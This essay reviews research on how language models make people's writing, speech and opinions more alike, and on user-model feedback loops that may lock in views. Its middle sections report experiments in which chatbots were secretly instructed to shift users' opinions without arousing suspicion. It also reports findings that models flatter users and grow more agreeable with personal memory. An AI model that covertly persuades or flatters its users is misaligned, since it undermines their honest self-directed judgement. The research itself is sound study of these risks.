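People who struggle with formal English have the most to gain from a model. Applicants to American colleges who have no tutor or essay coach can use a model in place of the help that richer applicants buy, as *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) notes. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions helped Indian participants finish their texts 35 percent faster and American participants 30 percent faster. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions to get this benefit, and they gained less from each one than the Americans did.

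Few people would regret a model correcting second-language writers' mistakes, but such corrections do not explain why the Indians' texts moved towards the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues counted grammatical errors and found that suggestions reduced them by a similar amount in both countries. Only the reduction among Americans was statistically significant.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release by a total of 372,793 college applicants. Essays written after the release had more varied words but less varied ideas, both within and between essays. Three controlled experiments found the same pattern. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their richer vocabulary.

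These changes were strongest among minority applicants. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the study, reports that these included linguistic minorities. Their essays became more alike in their ideas, whereas we would expect more variety if models had mainly freed these applicants to say what they could not say before. But perhaps some of them now write the conventional essay that coached applicants were already writing, which may improve their chances of admission. Similarity scores don't measure whether applicants think their essays say what they meant.

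### Whether people keep the model's words

A model can make people's texts more alike without affecting how they write the next one. In a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, which *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) treats as a forerunner, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a model trained only to predict text, or with one that had also been through preference training. Only the preference-trained model made the essays more alike. The text people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the sentences the model added.

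Speech is a better place to look for lasting influence, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since enlarged) reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

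People pick up words from a model much as they do from one another, and Yakura and colleagues found an effect about as large as in studies of human conversation. Their experiment lasted only one session, and few people would mind picking up a word like "mug". Still, it shows that a model's word choices can carry over into a person's speech without the person noticing. There are early signs that ideas carry over too. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that after people stopped using AI, their creative work on new tasks stayed more alike, although Dolan notes that only a few studies tested this.

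Yakura and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted English conversation to see whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory. They studied words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". They compared each one with a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release. If "delve" then became more common than its mixture, the gap estimates the effect of the release.

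Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted. The increase was a little over 30 percent in business and education podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin. When the researchers tested earlier dates as the starting point, they found no such rise.

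Use of "delve" fell from mid-2024 and ended up below the comparison in most of the categories. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of machine writing, and newer OpenAI models had largely stopped using it. We cannot separate these two causes, but if the publicity caused the fall, that would mean people resist a model's influence once they recognise it. Less publicised words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

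None of this shows that spoken English became less varied. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so a speaker who picks up "meticulous" may simply have one more word. The podcasts are evidence that ChatGPT influences speech, but this would narrow the language only if the new words pushed others out.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Several of the largest studies compare writing from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues measured the monthly variance in complexity across 778,311 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance declined in all three sources after the release. They also tested whether the amount of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance better than past variance alone.

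The tests found an influence of AI text on the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not on the local news. The positive results are open to doubt. The abstracts had been growing more uniform since at least 2018, although the trend later sped up. The Reddit test estimated the influence of AI text at 20 different monthly delays from only 83 months of data, which makes it easy to fit a pattern that isn't there. No such test can rule out other changes during the same years, such as in who posted stories on Reddit.

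Attribution is also a problem for the evidence from news in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a small version of GPT-4.1 complete up to 100,000 half-sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. The verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar sense were among the words the model overused in 24 of the 34 languages. By 2023 and 2024, the words the model overused most had become 15.1 percent more common in the news on average, while comparison words had become 4.5 percent less common.

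The favoured words became less common in eight of the languages. The remaining increase may have come from journalists absorbing the model's vocabulary, or from models writing or editing part of the news. Only the first would mean that people had taken on a new way of speaking, although readers see the words in both cases. Juzek also cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more of this vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike.

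The experiments answer part of the objection, since random assignment shows that a model can change how people write and speak. They don't show how much of the change since 2022 comes from models. The podcast study comes closest to measuring this because it has a comparison for each word and a clear starting date, but it covers vocabulary, not ideas or opinions.

### Which changes matter for self-formation

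Style matters least to most people. If the driver's chatbot replaces "knackered" with "exhausted", he can still see other ways of living, reflect on them and argue about them. It matters more where a way of speaking marks who someone is. *Should AI Mimic People?* reports on interviews and observed writing sessions with 13 Black Americans, who valued writing tools but felt that "it wasn't built for us". The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and some corrections felt hurtful. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* cites work by Holliday and Reed in which people softened their accents for voice assistants. Someone who keeps getting this treatment may come to see her family's way of talking as a mistake.

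The content a model suggests has wider effects, because it influences which possibilities a person considers, including ways of describing herself. In an experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's repository, 200 people introduced themselves to strangers using autocomplete. The researchers had trained the model to favour interests, work or hospitality, and the results suggest that this changed what people said about themselves. A woman whose software always suggests her job first has fewer occasions to think of herself in other ways.

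Writers also bring the dominant discourse to their stories themselves. In another experiment that the repository summarises, 414 people wrote stories with single-word suggestions that either followed or challenged stereotypes. Suggestions that challenged stereotypes sometimes led to less stereotypical stories, but most stories stayed stereotypical.

Changes of meaning bear most directly on self-formation, because other people can only answer a claim that someone has made. If the driver's email says that the rota has advantages and disadvantages, his manager has nothing to refute or concede, and the driver does not find out whether his complaint is justified. People also work out what they think partly by writing. Someone who accepts a model's balanced paragraph about money and happiness may stop before reaching a view of her own.

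The heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues were at least partly aware of what they had given up. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who had worked alone rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They may have been satisfied only because a paid essay for strangers did not seem worth more effort. A letter to an estranged brother would be a harder test, because the writer would have a reason to care whether the words were his own.

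## How models change what users think

A person can write a neutral essay about money and happiness without changing their own views on the subject. To test whether users adopt the views in a model's text, as the second half of premise 2 requires, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing and compare their answers with those of similar people who wrote without the model.

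### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from a GPT-3 writing assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People who had an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

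Haste explains part of the assistant's effect on the posts, since the fastest writers followed it most closely. But people who spent four to six minutes writing their five sentences also moved towards the assistant's side.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues applied the method to more contested subjects. They ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 people, both described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third saw no suggestions but read a list of the model's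 arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about tests with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments explain only part of the shift, and the rest comes from writing alongside the suggestions. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, these people probably started out further from the model's position than average, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

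The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person's views changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 and others alone. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who received suggestions again moved towards the model's side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change.

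Few people noticed the assistant's influence. About three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent of people noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their opinion, and 30 percent when they did not. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests a reason, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time that writers would otherwise have spent forming ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

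Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something changes what the writer believes. She may adjust her opinion to fit her essay because the mismatch is uncomfortable. She may infer her opinion from the essay, as she might infer that she was hungry from how much she ate. Or the arguments she has just used may come to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to distinguish between these explanations or to show whether the shift lasts. Both questions matter for self-formation, because a writer who concludes from her essay that she must be against the death penalty has changed her account of who she is, while one who only recalls certain arguments more easily may forget them by next week.

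### Why one warning failed and another worked

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift, and Naaman said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

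Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got the opposite result with chatbots. They had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or another political subject with a model instructed to change the participants' minds. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice reduced how much participants' opinions changed by about 48 percent. It did not significantly lower their general trust in AI, and telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

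A difference between the two kinds of help could explain this. People reading a chatbot's arguments can see that the words are not their own, so a warning gives them a reason to discount what they read. But when a writer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of her own sentence, and she may not apply a warning about the assistant to her own essay.

The failure may also be less complete than it sounds. Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided 1,097 people among four topics and several groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even with 1,216 people, the effect of the general warning in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment fell just short of statistical significance. Their first experiment, with 1,992 people, found a clear benefit.

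### Learning a bias from a biased system

People can also learn a way of judging from a machine and then apply it on their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed this with an image-recognition network and a question that has a right answer. They asked 50 people whether sets of 12 faces, each shown for half a second, were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" for 53 percent. A network trained on their answers chose it for 65 percent. Because the answers were inconsistent, the network made fewer errors in predicting them if it favoured the more common one.

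A new group of people then judged each set, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the two differed. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted. They called 50 percent of the sets sadder before they encountered the network, and 61 percent by the last round. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The effect was smaller when the researchers passed the network off as a person, so part of it came from people's trust in machines.

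People had little reason to resist being influenced about whether twelve strangers looked sad, because they had little stake in the answer. They may be less willing to change their ideas about marriage. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate system improves people's judgement, but questions about how to live usually have no agreed answer against which to check a model.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) examined how recommendations affect gender stereotyping. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose the traits that fitted their first impression. They did this first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommendations matched gender stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations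 went against the stereotypes, the bias disappeared and even reversed.

Because people also followed recommendations that went against stereotypes, a developer could use a model's advice to weaken a prevailing view. But people followed these unconventional recommendations less readily, so stereotypes have an advantage even when a model presents both kinds equally often. GPT-3.5's descriptions made the unconventional traits more persuasive than bare recommendations did. Allan and colleagues measured choices that people made with the advice in front of them, so their results don't show whether anyone thought differently about women and men afterwards.

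### From slanted models to ordinary ones

In all these experiments except the one with faces, researchers had slanted the system on purpose. The results show that a model can change its users' opinions, but not that ordinary models do so or that they move people towards prevailing views.

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant because they wanted to know what was possible. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions began to shift towards the writer's view, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the suggestions back to the assigned side.

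With the reminders, 86 percent of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the assigned side and at most 6 percent supported the other, a lead of at least 80 points. Suppose an ordinary assistant supports one side in 60 percent of its suggestions and the other in 40 percent, a lead of 20 points. Nobody has established that the effect on opinion is proportional to the lead, but if it were, the ordinary assistant would change opinions at most a quarter as much. On some questions, though, ordinary models are as one-sided as the experimental ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was that one-sided on most poll questions.

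Even a subtle slant can change what people think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw search results with AI summaries that took different stances on public issues, some stressing health benefits and others harms. Their attitudes and support for policies moved towards the stance of the summary they saw. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

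In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the same accurate facts about American defence spending. The chatbots differed only in the values that two of them appealed to. On average, the 336 participants' preferences moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, and these people held to their original positions more firmly. The study was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish or did not qualify.

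In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an ordinary model. They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher but had not told to take a side.

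Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored them from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, and 3.67 after summaries GPT-4o wrote from a deliberately liberal standpoint. Compared with Wikipedia's, the ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones.

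This is the best evidence that an ordinary model can shift opinions, but it is weak. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the ordinary summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. Wikipedia has its own standpoint, so the result is a difference between two sources, not a departure from neutrality. It is also unclear whether readers moved towards a prevailing view. A liberal account of a strike resembles the most common kind of political text in the training data, but about half of American voters would probably prefer a different account.

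Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that such effects "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots for factual information". Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether small influences add up in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 American voters used for twelve weeks, the first four to get accustomed to it. For the remaining eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used the unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

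Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, these shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This counts against the idea that the effect builds up with repetition, although even they had only about two such conversations in eight weeks.

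Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test before the eight weeks began. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. More than half of the resulting shift in opinion remained three weeks later. Few other studies have measured whether such changes last. The table shows these results alongside those of Jakesch and colleagues and Shu and colleagues, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary.

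| What people did | The model's slant | When researchers asked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a post with suggestions | Deliberate and strong | After the task | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Read two history summaries | None added | After reading | 0.14 |
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks | Deliberate, hidden, on one subject | At the end | 0.034 |
| Discussed social media for pay | Deliberate | Soon afterwards | 0.168 |
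| The same discussion | Deliberate | Three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation | Deliberate | Straight afterwards | 0.36 |

The small effect over eight weeks is more reassuring about a company that secretly wants to win votes than about the defaults of ordinary models. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any influence from its defaults affected both groups and cancelled out. A hidden agenda also can act only when a relevant topic comes up, whereas defaults can influence the answer whenever a woman asks for advice about her career. Everyday questions of money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform, while abortion made up 0.04 percent.

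None of these experiments tested premise 2 directly. A direct test would involve giving some people an ordinary model and others a model with different or more varied defaults, then comparing the two groups' ideas of a good life after several months.

### When the model returns the user's own view

The suggestions that drifted towards the writer's side in 2023 raise the opposite worry, that models repeat users' own opinions back to them instead of society's. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that sycophantic chatbots affirm users' beliefs almost 50 percent more than other people do when judging the same situation, and that users trust and prefer these chatbots.

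Models can also change what users think by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a response to an imaginary dispute, and in the other they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. Sycophantic responses changed how people judged the conflict and made them less inclined to repair it. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother may become more certain of the view he already had and less likely to listen to his brother's.

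In the experiment with imaginary disputes, the alternative to the sycophantic response was one that matched the consensus of other people. Using consensus as the remedy is reasonable when someone has behaved badly and wants to hear otherwise, but less so when the consensus itself is in question, as it would be for a woman whose whole village thinks she was wrong to refuse a marriage.

Models may also harm users outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares models that affirm a user's views with neutral ones and, in some of its studies, with ones that challenge the user. It reports that the affirming models made dealing with people feel like harder work over time. Since people mostly discover their mistakes through others, this could harm self-formation even if every opinion the user holds is her own.

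Personalisation makes some models more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students and used it to generate new answers. With a short profile of the user in its memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overly agreeable advice 45 percent more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 33 percent more often. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

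Political explanations, by contrast, moved closer to a student's outlook only when the model could infer that outlook. Forty-five percent of the students said Claude Sonnet 4 had done this at least fairly well, and 71 percent said the same of GPT-4.1 Mini. The number of students is small, and they rated the explanations without reporting any change in their own opinions.

### Prevailing views for some users and their own for others

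Both worries can be justified at once, because a model can return a user's view only if it has some sign of what that view is. Otherwise, it gives its default view. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same pattern in their questionnaires, where the answers were left-leaning for an anonymous questioner and more conservative for a declared Republican.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied slant and sycophancy separately in one experiment. People used AI search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The information favoured or opposed the system, and the tone was neutral or highly flattering. Slant strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Flattery was limited to tone, so the experiment does not show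 what happens when a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed.

If this pattern holds more widely, the main risk for people with settled views is hearing those views repeated. People without settled views, such as the teenager who asks what a good working life looks like or an adult who is rethinking her life, mostly risk taking on the prevailing ones. If the adult's chatbot has a memory, it may also encourage her to remain the person she was months ago, because its profile of her is out of date.

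A single answer can also both agree with the user and repeat a common assumption. Suppose the woman who is raising her nephew complains to a chatbot that her sister doesn't do her share. The chatbot might take her side and, in the same paragraph, treat the sisters' household as temporary until one of them marries. She would probably notice the agreement more than the assumption, because the agreement concerns what she asked about. Most studies of sycophancy would count only the agreement.

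### Chatbots that disagree

Some experiments have used chatbots to make people's views less rigid. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the user's own party or of the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. They expected the largest effects when a supporter of the user's own party disagreed or a supporter of the other party agreed. The baseline was a supporter of the user's own party who agreed.

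People's preference for their own party over the other fell by about 11 percent when an apparent opponent agreed with them, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other side. They also thought the parties were closer together on the issue. The preference fell by about 7 percent when an apparent ally disagreed with them, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own side. People's own positions on the issue did not change in either case.

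After at least four weeks, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally saw more distance between their own position and their party's. This modest result is relevant to self-formation because someone who sees that distance knows that her party does not decide what she thinks. The Republican who is starting to doubt the party's position on immigration could benefit from such a conversation.

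Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot either opposed the participant's views, supported them or gave both sides. Those who had faced opposition changed their opinions more, and those who had received support used more agreeable language with their human partner. Song and colleagues interpret the changes of opinion as openness, but the changes could equally be ordinary persuasion, since a chatbot that argues against everything a person says also gives her reasons to switch sides. Evidence of openness would have to show that people had become more willing to consider several views, not just the opposite one.

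In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Republicans and Democrats argued for or against their own views with a chatbot's help. The effect on their attitudes towards the other party also depended on how the researchers designed the dialogue.

Kim and colleagues' participants found the unexpected pairings less satisfying, although the quality of the discussion stayed the same or improved by objective measures. Song and colleagues' participants trusted the opposing chatbot less. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a reason to avoid this kind of disagreement, even when it would benefit users.

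## Whether models and users lock each other into existing views

Premise 3 is that later models are trained on what users write, which entrenches the views that models already reproduce. This requires four steps. First, a model learns a view from people's text or ratings. Second, some of its users adopt the view. Third, those users express it in posts, essays and ratings, some of which reach a later model's training data. Fourth, the later model treats this material as new evidence of what people think, and presents the view more often or more firmly.

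Suppose a model has learned from old stories that two sisters who raise a child together are only filling in until one of them marries. A user picks up this assumption from the model's advice and repeats it on a parenting forum. The next model's training data then contains one more text with that assumption, and the first model helped produce that text.

Experiments support the second link, at least for models that researchers deliberately slanted, and Anthropic's summary of its training data shows that users' text can be used to train models. Researchers have studied the fourth link least, although the loop can entrench a view only if the view comes back stronger. They use "lock-in" for the worst outcome, in which a belief has become dominant and even good evidence can hardly dislodge it.

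### Model collapse and echo chambers

The loop is easy to confuse with model collapse, the damage that builds up when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that the rarest content in the original data disappears. Chance alone can cause this. If one story in 1,000 features a household of two sisters, and a model writes 1,000 stories for its successor to learn from, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them features such a household. If none does, the successor has no way to recover it.

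Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* reports that a prompt about fourteenth-century architecture led the ninth generation of one model to list types of jackrabbit. The output degraded only slightly when the researchers kept some of the original data in each round.

Model collapse can happen without users, since nobody has to read the text or believe it. Training models on earlier models' output can also favour the majority view if preference training sharpens each model's answers. In the earlier example, the corpus splits 60/40 on whether adult children should take in their ageing parents. If preference training again squares each view's share before rescaling, the first model gives the majority view in 69 percent of its answers. A second model that learned only from those answers would give it in about 84 percent, and a third in 96 percent. If half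 of each new corpus still came from people who were split 60/40, the majority view would level off at 75 percent of the corpus and 90 percent of the answers.

Fresh human text therefore limits the drift, as long as the people who write it have not moved towards the model themselves. If premise 3 is right, they have, so their text limits the drift less.

Echo chambers in recommender systems are also different. These systems choose which posts or videos each person sees, and the usual fear is that they show each group its own opinions until the groups drift apart. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers mostly train a language model on its users collectively, so the danger is one large echo chamber for everyone. Personalising the model would only replace it with many small ones. The researchers also note that the evidence on recommender systems conflicts,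 and that systematic reviews have not settled whether the echo chambers exist.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues describe the loop with a mathematical model in which one language model and its users all estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how well children do, on average, when two sisters raise them. In each round, the language model and every user each make an observation that is right on average but contains random error. They then combine their own observations with information from others, giving more weight to the more certain source.

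The measure of certainty is precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. Write p for the precision that someone's own observations support, which grows by the same amount each round. Write u for a user's total precision, and m for the language model's. In the next round they become:

u = p + λ2 × (the previous m)

m = p + λ1 × (the previous u, added up over all users)

The trust weight λ2 is how much a user trusts the language model, and λ1 is how strongly the language model learns from each user. At a weight of 0, the listener ignores the speaker. At 1, the listener takes the speaker's stated certainty at face value, and weights in between discount it. Users do not talk to one another.

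The equations assume a mistake that real people and companies could easily make. A user who thinks that such children struggle tells the chatbot so. The chatbot learns from her and from others, and later tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly her own. The developer likewise treats users' text as independent of what the chatbot told them.

### The threshold

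Suppose there are N − 1 users and one language model, making N in total. If every user becomes more certain by one unit, the model's certainty rises by λ1 for each user, or (N − 1) × λ1 in total. Each user's certainty then rises by λ2 times that amount, so the original one-unit increase leads to a further increase of (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units. The increases shrink with each round if this product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

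Qiu and colleagues derive the same result from a trust matrix, a table of who trusts whom and by how much:

| | Trust in the model | Trust in each user |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | λ1 |
| Each user | λ2 | 0 |

The full matrix has N rows and N columns, because every user has her own. What happens in the long run depends on its largest eigenvalue, η. This is the factor by which certainty grows each round once the ratio between the language model's certainty and the users' has settled down. Leaving out new observations, the settled pattern has to satisfy two equations:

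η × m = (N − 1) × λ1 × u

η × u = λ2 × m

Substituting the second into the first gives η² = (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. When η is above 1, the echo alone makes certainty grow without limit, so the threshold is (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1.

With 1,000 users and one language model, N is 1,001. If both trust weights are 0.03, the product is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9. One unit of certainty returns as 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the total never exceeds 10. New observations arrive at a steady rate and keep their share of influence, so everyone's belief converges on the truth.

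If both weights rise to 0.04, the product is 1.6. After 40 rounds, or 20 round trips, the echo of the first observations has grown about 12,000-fold, while a user's own evidence has grown only 40-fold since the first round. Whatever the group happened to think early on now outweighs anything its members see. Their belief settles on a fixed value, they become ever more certain of it, and the probability that this value is exactly the truth is zero. In numerical tests by Qiu and colleagues, all 15 runs settled on a false value when the product was 1.1, and all converged towards the truth when it was 0.9.

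"False" here means only that the value is not exactly right. In the example with weights of 0.04, the equations imply that the group's error would typically be less than 2 percent of the error in one person's single observation, so locking onto that value would do little harm. The error is this small because the early belief already averages the observations of 1,000 people, whose random errors mostly cancel out.

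The result is more troubling when people start with the same error, because averaging cannot remove it. If nearly everyone begins by assuming that such households are makeshift, the early average contains that assumption, and later experience cannot correct it in time. This is close to the "value-lock" that Bender, Gebru and colleagues feared in 2021. The mathematical model does not include shared errors, so its theorem does not show how often they occur.

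### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The same model played an authority that the simulated people believed to be an expert, but that drew its opinions from theirs. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their beliefs according to how much the researchers had set them to trust it.

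The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's 2016 election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

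Views became less varied on all four topics, and each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9. Some changed their views abruptly. One simulated person initially believed that "RBG's pride cost her legacy by not retiring earlier" but, after hearing from the authority, concluded that her resilience had justified staying. Eight runs with different topics and starting distributions gave similar results.

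Lock-in did not preserve the initially dominant view in these simulations. The Ginsburg group began with no dominant view and acquired an extreme one. A feedback loop could therefore move a society away from its present assumptions as well as entrench them, which counts against the claim that the loop favours the status quo.

But the instructions may have caused some of the extremity. They required each simulated person to be "keen to update", to state a belief in fewer than ten words, to take an unambiguous stance, and not to call the issue complex, which real people often do. The simulation also gave them no new evidence about the topics, so it could not test whether their final beliefs would have resisted such evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and leave it for future work.

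### What real conversations show

To look for signs of the loop outside a simulation, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Jiang and colleagues had also used. It contained 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, because most of those came from automated use.

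Language models extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", and software arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Most of the analysis used the concepts the researchers call value-laden, the 2.5 percent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

The main measure takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of a concept tree that contains both. It scores 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest shared branch for every pair has 1,000, the score is 1 − log(1,000,000/1,000)/log(1,000,000) = 0.5.

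The researchers tested whether variety fell over time. They also tested whether its trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model, which they assumed had learned from more recent human data. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of a switch would point to the new version. On the main measure, the results for value-laden concepts were:

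| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the period, GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Trend over the period, GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Trend at three version switches | Turned downward at all three |
| Heavy users after version switches | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The first three rows are statistically significant. The fall with GPT-4 supports the hypothesis, but the rise with GPT-3.5 contradicts it just as clearly. Qiu and colleagues consider whether people moved their specialised tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this would explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

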